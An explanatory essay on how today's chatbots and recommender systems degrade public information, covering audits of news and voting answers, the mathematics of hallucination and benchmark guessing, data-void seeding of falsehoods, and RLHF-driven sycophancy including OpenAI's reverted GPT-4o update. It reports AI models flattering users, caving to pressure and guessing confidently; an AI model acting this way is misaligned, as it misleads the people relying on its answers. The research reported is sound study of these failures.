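# Risks to public information from language models before general intelligence

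## What are the risks to shared information, and why do they not need general intelligence?

Much of what people read now reaches them through language models, which are programs that write text, and recommender systems, which select what each person sees online. Since about 2021 researchers have asked whether such systems could make a society worse at establishing facts and correcting its mistakes. The worry is about programs already in wide use and the incentives of the firms that run them, so it does not depend on artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can.

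### The systems

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. Developers build modern ones in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation a little more probable. This process also stores a great deal of information about the world in those numbers. But the model is trained to predict probable text, and a probable sentence can be false. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, explain that a model trained on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may rate "Leila owns a cat" as fairly likely, even if she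 doesn't.

Developers then train the model on human feedback. People write sample answers and compare pairs of the model's answers, marking the one they prefer. Developers train a scoring program to predict those preferences and adjust the language model until its answers score well, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, and developers use such checks in training too. No automatic check exists for whether a mayor misled the council, so the score for that answer depends largely on what raters found convincing.

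A chatbot that relies only on what it learned in training has no information about this morning's news. An answer engine adds a search. Software turns the user's question into queries, fetches pages and places passages from them in the model's input. The model then writes a reply from those passages, usually with links. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe these systems as rivals to search engines for questions that call for synthesis. They add that how a model weighs conflicting pages remains largely opaque.

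A recommender system ranks content but doesn't write it. It estimates how likely each user is to click on, reply to, share or keep watching each available item, combines these estimates into a score, and sorts the user's feed by that score. Together, these measured actions are called engagement.

### Three terms

Nobody has time to check everything, so people depend on others for most of what they know. Suppose a town's tap water starts to smell. A resident complains, a laboratory tests a sample, and the local paper prints the result. The water company disputes a figure, and the paper corrects it. Residents now hold an accurate belief that few of them could have reached alone. *Public epistemics* means how accurately a whole society forms beliefs, how well it reasons, and whether it fixes its errors.

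*Ground truth* means the facts that observation or records establish. A shop's opening hours are one example, since anyone can visit and check them. As Weidinger and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers use the term more narrowly for the reference answers in a dataset, and those answers can be wrong.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that a decision causes for people other than those who make it. For example, when a driver leaves the engine running outside a school to avoid restarting it, the children breathe the fumes.

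### The argument in four steps

1. Current systems can already produce and select text on a scale that human writers and editors cannot match.
2. Firms deploy them for returns they can measure, such as subscriptions, advertising revenue, time spent and wages saved.
3. Those returns are not accuracy, and they follow accuracy only loosely.
4. When the text is wrong, most of the cost falls on people outside the firm.

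If all four hold, firms will put out more error than the public would accept if it were deciding, for the same reason that factories without pollution rules put out too much smoke. This argument does not depend on machines being smarter than people.

The claim that these risks do not need general intelligence is the easiest to support. Weidinger and colleagues recount that in 2020 a college student published a blog post written almost unaided by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and few readers noticed that AI had written it. By one estimate that Marchal and colleagues cite, AI now writes some or all of about 9% of newly published US news articles. That figure measures volume, which is a poor guide to damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, argues that what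 matters about synthetic content in general is its effect on a society's ability to coordinate and respond, and this effect depends on audiences, distribution and checking as well as quantity.

A firm can count its new subscribers by the afternoon, but to learn how many of a million answers about tenancy law were correct, it would have to pay lawyers to read a sample. Firms do have some reason to care about accuracy, because customers may abandon a product that misleads them. Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, observed that within weeks of launching AI-written search summaries, Google had scaled them back somewhat amid complaints about their quality. But customers react only to errors they notice. A wrong answer that nobody catches loses the firm no money and may even please the user. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*,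 count optimization for user satisfaction among the training practices that can themselves harden people's existing views.

A subscriber who acts on bad advice is a party to the transaction, so that loss is not a pure externality, though the subscriber could hardly have judged the advice's quality beforehand. Harm to bystanders is a clearer example. Bender and colleagues describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The 272 experts in the survey *Prioritizing Risks from AI* judged that AI users and affected people were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it bore most responsibility for reducing them. These judgments are consistent with the argument, but they cover 24 kinds of risk, many unrelated to information, and don't measure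 who has actually been harmed.

### Accident, misuse and the loss of correction

The mistranslation that led to the man's arrest was an accident, but the robocalls that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024 were deliberate. They used a synthetic imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge people to "save their vote" for November instead of voting in the primary. Weidinger and colleagues list false output that misleads an ordinary user under misinformation, and the deliberate production of falsehood under malicious use. The distinction matters in practice because authorities can trace and prosecute a caller, whereas behind a mistranslation there is only a product that sometimes makes errors.

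*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and systemic risk, which arises from the way many systems fit into society. It places the erosion of shared knowledge under systemic risk. This erosion can happen even if nobody misuses AI and no single system is faulty.

A mistaken belief does less harm when the means of correcting it still work. A tourist whose chatbot says that British drivers keep to the right will soon learn otherwise from the road, the signs and the other drivers. The harm is greater when the means of correction also degrade. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical government agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule and verifies every commenter's identity, so that fake submissions are rare. Officials have long treated a coherent,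 well-argued letter as a sign that its author knew something about the subject and cared enough to spend time on it. Once everyone drafts with AI, a polished letter is no longer good evidence of either. The agency then misreads what the public thinks, even though every submission is genuine and admissible.

In an earlier, cruder episode in 2017, automated submissions swamped a US consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Identity checks would have helped there, but they would do nothing about the ghostwritten letters.

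Relying on a model can also make people less likely to correct its errors. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on the more accurate one. Over 1,000 questions, the better model gives 10 wrong answers and the worse one gives 500. If users of the better model check nothing, all 10 errors get through, so the worse model does less damage only if its users catch more than 490 of its errors. People may well be that wary of a model that is wrong half the time. But if the worse model were right 90% of the time, they would still have to catch more than 90 of its 100 errors, which is a lot to expect. The suggestion is more plausible if people also ask the trusted model many more questions, or more serious ones, and they probably do.

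*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording takes the place of checking. The paper attributes this condition to the architecture of generative systems, which it says have no internal means of verifying anything. That looks too strong for current products, since Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that compare several sources and backtrack when the findings conflict. The idea describes readers better, because someone who receives a finished answer can accept or reject it but has less opportunity to see how the evidence was weighed.

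### How the concern developed

Bender and her co-authors wrote mainly about the problems with ever larger models, including energy use and the biases in web text. They also pointed out that readers assume a fluent passage comes from somebody who means it and will answer for it, but with a language model there may be no such person. They foresaw that generated text would end up in later training sets and carry its distortions with it.

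Weidinger and her colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published their survey in December 2021. DeepMind (2021) listed the Bender paper among the research it built on. The survey describes 21 risks in six areas and deliberately leaves out superintelligence and any risk that depends on capabilities several years away. It labels each risk as observed or anticipated. It listed false answers as observed and cheaper disinformation as anticipated, a little over two years before the New Hampshire calls. The survey also leaves out benefits, so it is not an overall assessment of the technology.

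In the following years, attention went largely to catastrophic risks. John Wihbey, a media scholar at Northeastern University, told Hendrix in 2024 that the preoccupation with existential risk had prompted him to look at "middle tier problems", which arise as AI comes to mediate journalism, social media and opinion polling. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which Wihbey co-wrote, treats AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information at once. A model writes text, passes on other people's text, and learns from what people write next.

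### Three mechanisms

The position paper *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026) brings these points together. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, psychologists who study misinformation. The paper identifies three main ways in which AI could weaken people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs, think things through and keep their sources of information sound.

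*Persuasion and manipulation* includes deliberate uses such as political manipulation, fraud and radicalization. It also includes unintended influence, above all sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. How much any of this shifts public opinion is disputed.

*Cognitive offloading* means using the body or the surroundings to spare mental effort. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the examples of tilting one's head to read sideways print and saving passwords on a computer, which do little harm. The paper also describes a special case, belief offloading, in which a person hands over something that guides later reasoning and action. A saved password only opens one account, but if a person adopts a chatbot's answer on whether immigration lowers wages, that belief affects how they read the next news story and perhaps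 how they vote.

Yang and colleagues argue that offloading thinking to AI is qualitatively different from offloading it to earlier technologies, and that it risks cognitive decline. Elise Silva, an information researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, raised a similar concern with Hendrix about the skill of comparing sources, which takes effort to learn. She also acknowledged that people have long feared losing abilities to new technology, "and we're okay still". That precedent is somewhat reassuring, but earlier tools such as calculators did not offer opinions on political issues such as immigration.

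*Feedback loops* arise because people and AI learn from each other. Wihbey describes a loop in which a model leads people to believe something, they talk and write accordingly, and their words are used to train the next model. Loops can also form between AI systems. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that, while compiling a report on market sentiment, picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse from social media. The agent reports it as news, other systems repeat it, and soon several apparently independent sources agree. Yang and colleagues write that such loops already make ideas more alike and may eventually split people into groups with little common ground.

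Researchers also study whether models trained repeatedly on AI output lose accuracy and variety, which they call model collapse. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models a wider loop in which people exchange beliefs while an AI system feeds them information and retrains on the result. According to the paper, the conditions under which such a system stabilizes or becomes unstable remain largely unexplored.

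Yang and colleagues expect the three mechanisms to strengthen one another, because someone who has stopped comparing sources is easier to persuade, and what that person then posts becomes training material. However, showing that each mechanism exists would not show that they strengthen one another.

The same authors think AI "could be an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they do not expect this to happen by default. Marchal and colleagues describe how an agent could explain a doctor's or lawyer's jargon to a layperson, look for conflicts of interest in the advice and suggest questions to ask. Other agents could check claims in bulk, argue the minority view in a committee that agrees too readily, or help transcribe oral traditions that are not in any archive. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose paper is about failure, also allow that easier reasoning and coordination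 may make new kinds of institution possible. Little of this requires AI more intelligent than the systems that cause the worry, so the remedies Yang and colleagues propose go beyond the design of AI systems to institutions and the incentives around them.

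## How often are AI answers wrong, and what makes them wrong?

Published error rates for AI answers in 2025 and 2026 range from about 5% to 90%. Some chatbots did far worse than others, but much of that range comes from differences in what testers counted as an error.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI news answers with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 of the answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether they presented opinion as fact or added a slant missing from the source. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind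 in 81%.

The 45% figure counts problems with sourcing and context as well as accuracy. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as a missing source or a link to a page that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

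The rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found them in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a number that kept changing. The Orbán question has no definitive factual answer, so the rating depends partly on a journalist's view of what a fair answer looks like. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they asked each assistant to use their own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. These are reasons to compare the findings with tests that have a clearer answer key, though they don't make the findings wrong.

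A publisher can lose trust, as well as visits, when another firm's AI product makes errors of this kind. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### Answers about voting

Voting rules make a better test, because an official page usually states the deadline. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers seven products before the US midterms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. Innovating for the Public Good, which Page Gardner founded, commissioned the study. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a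 deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming each product supplied the same number of answers. A voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer therefore depended heavily on which product they used. Across all the study's questions, which also covered candidates' backgrounds and likely winners, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

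A second test had similar results to the first. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. They used official sources to write a full answer to each voter question, then compared the models' replies with those answers. In English, 12% of replies were wrong, half of them outdated and half inaccurate. One model, Meta's Muse Spark, twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. Another 16% of replies were basically correct but left out something that could get a ballot rejected or a voter turned away. Counting those omissions as errors raises the error rate to nearly 30%.

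Both studies had weaknesses, some common to most audits of this kind and some particular to each. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, although a model can give different answers to the same question. They chose ten states partly because the rules there had changed or were in dispute, so their figures are probably worse than a national average would be. They also accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

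Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a harsher result from the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on various subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, about three times the rate for voting rules. This may be partly because a long answer has more chances to go wrong. If an answer makes 20 separate claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is about a third.

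People ask chatbots about elections much more often just when these errors matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in the week it examined. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share was above 5% on Election Day.

### Do newer models do better?

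AI answers are probably improving, though few testers have repeated the same test. The BBC repeated its test as part of the EBU project, and the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The comparison is not exact, because the second round used the free versions of the assistants and the first apparently did not. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there does not seem to have been a 2026 round.

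Other observers have also seen progress. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, began with 497 responses collected in late 2025. The center called technically accurate responses "a key improvement" but objected that the products often failed to send voters to official sites. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He also asked what the alternative was, since most voters will not spend hours in a county clerk's office.

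The main contrary evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. A chatbot that starts answering questions it used to decline can give more false answers even while its knowledge improves, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the models became less capable. In the BBC and EBU tests, refusals fell from 3% to 0.5%.

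Products available at the same time also differ widely. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked English voter questions in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89% accurately and completely, and Muse Spark 61%. They tested the free versions, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

### Why a text predictor makes things up

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such errors to both stages of training.

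In the first stage the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that it will produce falsehoods even if everything in that text is true. Their proof connects writing to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose a tester collects plausible statements, half of them true ones from the kind of text the model trained on and half picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The tester counts a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability, namely one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Then:

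error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible falsehoods) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Ordinary pretraining keeps this gap small because a model with a large gap could lower its training error just by rescaling its probabilities.

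The formula follows from the two kinds of mistake a model can make when judging whether statements are true. If the model rates a falsehood above the threshold, it will sometimes write that falsehood. If it rates many true statements below the threshold, then, because it is calibrated, it must spend a matching share of its output on low-rated statements. Nearly all of that output will be false when plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. The formula includes a factor of two because each kind of mistake was measured on only half of the test statements.

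Birthdays fit these conditions well. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved a version of this bound that did not account for users' questions or the option of replying "I don't know".

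Facts that appear only once in a text indicate how many facts it leaves out. A text might mention birthdays 1,000 times, with 200 of those mentions about people whose birthday appears only once. If the text continued, roughly a fifth of the next mentions would be about people whose birthdays had not come up before, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the text well will write about such people's birthdays at about that rate, with no information about the dates.

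The bound applies to the overall error rate, so a model could still memorize some facts it saw only once. But a single mention gives the model little to learn from, whereas Einstein's birthday appears often in training data, and models seldom get it wrong. The same pattern appears in academic references, which models have often invented. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT made up only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus.

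Models also make errors on questions that don't depend on arbitrary facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives words in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. More capable models can avoid errors of this type, but they cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, by reasoning.

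### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable only for a model that has been through pretraining and nothing else. A program with a small database of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would be poor at imitating human text.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* takes a much bleaker view. It argues that generative systems cannot verify anything internally, so hallucination is the normal result of sampling from a model of language, and larger models become more fluent without getting closer to the truth. This is hard to reconcile with research, cited by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was correct. If a model carries a usable signal of its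 own uncertainty, developers can train it to decline to answer when its uncertainty is high.

### The incentive to guess

The second stage of training could teach models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure, and it has reduced some errors, such as the repetition of common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests of AI models discourage such answers. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the question sets developers use to compare their models. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

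Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is 60% confident in its answer, its expected score is 0.6 points for answering and 0 for abstaining. Even at 5% confidence, answering has the higher expected score, so the best strategy for a model, as for a student, is never to leave a blank. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best results on such a test will tend to pick one that guesses.

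The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, set by a confidence threshold *t* that the question states openly. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer now costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's confidence is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*), which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). The −*pt* on both sides cancels, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence *p* exceeds the threshold *t*.

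If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) For the same model with 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain. Over 100 such questions, always guessing would earn about 60 points under ordinary marking and lose about 60 under this rule. If *t* were 0.5, the penalty would be 1 point and answering would still be worthwhile, with an expected score of 0.2.

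The derivation is sound, but it covers only what a score rewards, not how many errors in real products come from that reward. To measure that, developers would have to train otherwise similar models under both kinds of marking and compare them. Benchmarks are also only one influence. Raters and customers may prefer a confident answer, and a model can go wrong by agreeing with a mistaken user.

Failing to answer can also do harm. In Gardner's account, 32% of the Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. Someone who can't find out the registration deadline may miss it, just like someone given the wrong date. The right confidence threshold for answering therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this but think it impractical to set a separate penalty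 for every use, so they want each question to include a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

### Errors that come from the sources

The guessing incentive explains invented birthdays better than it explains wrong voting deadlines. De la Fuente and colleagues had web search switched on, and the correct rules were on official sites. Under those conditions, a model can still retrieve the wrong page or mistake the right page for something else.

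Old pages are one cause of wrong answers. A county's 2024 notice may differ from its 2026 notice only in the dates. DeepSeek's model gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers, in some cases citing dates from the 2024 election.

Satire also causes errors. Shao describes how Google's AI summaries repeated as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. In the EBU study, Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a Radio France comedy segment, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. There was plenty of reporting on the incident, but the question had told Gemini to use Radio France where possible, which may have led it to the comedy segment.

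The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot uses. When Gardner's researchers asked questions that echoed attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. The share going to local news rose to 31%, and the share going to partisan outlets also rose, but only to 8.3%. A voter who asks about a rumor in the rumor's own terms gets an answer drawn from different sources than a voter who asks a neutral question.

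### How a few pages can become an answer

The worst case is a data void, the term researchers use for a subject on which there is almost nothing to find. Suppose someone invents a medical term and publishes two pages about it. When a user asks a chatbot what the term means, the search returns those two pages because no others contain it. The pages agree, and the model writes a definition with links to them. To the user, it looks much like an answer about a well-documented condition such as asthma. But two false pages about asthma would be outnumbered by thousands of accurate ones. The pages about the invented term can also enter a later model's training text, where again nothing would contradict them.

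The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström ran an experiment with an invented disease called bixonimania. According to the fact-checking network SEE Check, her paper was deliberately absurd. It listed fictional authors from a "Department of Advanced Human Trickery", claimed that some of the research took place aboard the USS Enterprise from *Star Trek*, and stated in the first paragraph that the disease did not exist. Chatbots began to mention the illness anyway. Researchers then cited it as real in a medical paper. Osmanović Thunström suspects that they asked an AI system for rare conditions, saw a reference that looked credible, and never read it.

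She told SEE Check that a claim will become a fact if it is repeated often enough in the data. In her own experiment, though, the invented disease needed little repetition, because it had no genuine literature to compete with. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could plant a falsehood about measles. It does show how weak the checks were, since reading one paragraph would have exposed the hoax. Once a real journal has printed the disease's name, the next person to look it up finds a source that seems independent.

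### Seeding or silence?

Political actors can exploit the same weakness. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, and chatbots have sometimes cited it. One explanation is that the operators publish in bulk so that AI companies' software will collect the pages and models will repeat the claims. People who favor this explanation point to the huge number of near-identical articles on sites that seem to attract few human readers. Others reply that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable outlets have hardly covered a subject. If so, the main cause is the lack of good pages, whatever the operators intended.

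Both could be true, since seeding probably works best on subjects with few other sources. De la Fuente and colleagues say that earlier research by their institute found adversaries influencing chatbots by targeting subjects with little authoritative information. The disagreement is over subjects that reliable outlets do cover. If bulk publishing had changed the models themselves, the planted claims should also appear in answers on those subjects.

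In the voting study, De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions containing false or misleading claims about matters such as noncitizen voting and tampering with voting machines. Fact-checkers and election officials have written about these claims at length. No model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time in English, though Muse Spark and Gemini gave vague or hedging replies to around a fifth of the questions. Another language model did most of the grading, and analysts checked a 5% sample. The questions concerned American controversies and not the Pravda network's output, so the results can't settle the dispute, but they fit the view that models are less likely to repeat false claims when many reliable pages cover the subject.

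AI companies could block the sites if seeding is the main problem, but if the gaps are the main problem, some other site will fill them.

Many gaps in published information have nothing to do with propaganda. In the Spanish answers Gardner describes, only 15% of the official sources cited led to a page in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers. A shortage of official Spanish pages may partly explain the difference, though the models may also handle Spanish less well. Local contests have a similar problem. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, and these are often the contests with the least published information.

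One way to fill such gaps is to give the model a reliable source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (October 2026) announced that ChatGPT was now using voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials and monitors it for changes. That should help with deadlines and polling places, but it won't help a voter choose between two little-known judges.

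## Do chatbots learn to tell people what they want to hear?

A chatbot with reliable sources can still give a wrong answer by going along with a mistaken user. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it factual questions and then pressed it over several turns to accept a different answer. With no special instructions, the model was right 59.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and fell to 8.7% when they told it to put agreement first. By default, the model therefore got many questions wrong that it was able to answer correctly.

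Sycophancy also includes approving of what a user has done or plans to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of conduct. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the cases, members of a Reddit forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time. Forum members can misjudge who is at fault, but the result held when the researchers used other people's judgments as the baseline.

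### From raters' preferences to agreeable answers

The scoring program that developers train on raters' choices gives each answer a number, called a reward. A widely used formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links rewards to choices. If answer A has reward *r*(A) and answer B has reward *r*(B), then

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is a logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

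Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A agrees, answer B corrects the mistake, and raters choose A 55% of the time. By the formula, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards without moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for this kind of training.) In their version, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

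original probability × e^(*βr*),

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard the training pushes. The odds of agreeing are therefore multiplied by (0.55/0.45)^*β*. If the original model agreed with the claim about the Great Wall 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 34% of the time when *β* is 1, 54% when it is 5, and 76% when it is 10. The raters were almost indifferent, yet hard training on their choices produces a model that usually agrees.

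The amplification is weaker if the original model rarely agreed. At a *β* of 10, a model that started out agreeing 1% of the time would reach only 7%. A few strong preferences for correction can also outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. If raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons but only 5% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because that answer was dangerous, the average difference in reward would slightly favor correction.

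Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake or to those that correct it. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, then generated and scored 64 responses of each kind per question. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

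In the Great Wall example, subtracting 0.20 from the reward of every answer that endorses the false claim would cancel the effect. Shapira and colleagues derive a general version of this penalty but have not trained a model with it. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at what they believe.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also grades the answer. Paid raters usually grade answers to other people's questions, but users who click thumbs-up in a chatbot are grading answers to their own.

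### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI added such clicks to its training in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model flatter people, validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

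OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

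OpenAI published no figures on how much each change contributed, so its account doesn't establish that the clicks caused the problem. The account does show that the company trusted a favorable measure of user approval over its own testers' doubts. OpenAI reversed the update within days, but the flattery was conspicuous, and a milder form would be harder to notice.

### Personal conflicts and political views

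Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people on how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some used a version that endorsed their behavior about as often as leading commercial models did, and the others used a version that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" than the second group did, and their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower.

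The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In one of them, the flattering reply raised their sense of being right by 2.04 points. The effect did not differ significantly depending on whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

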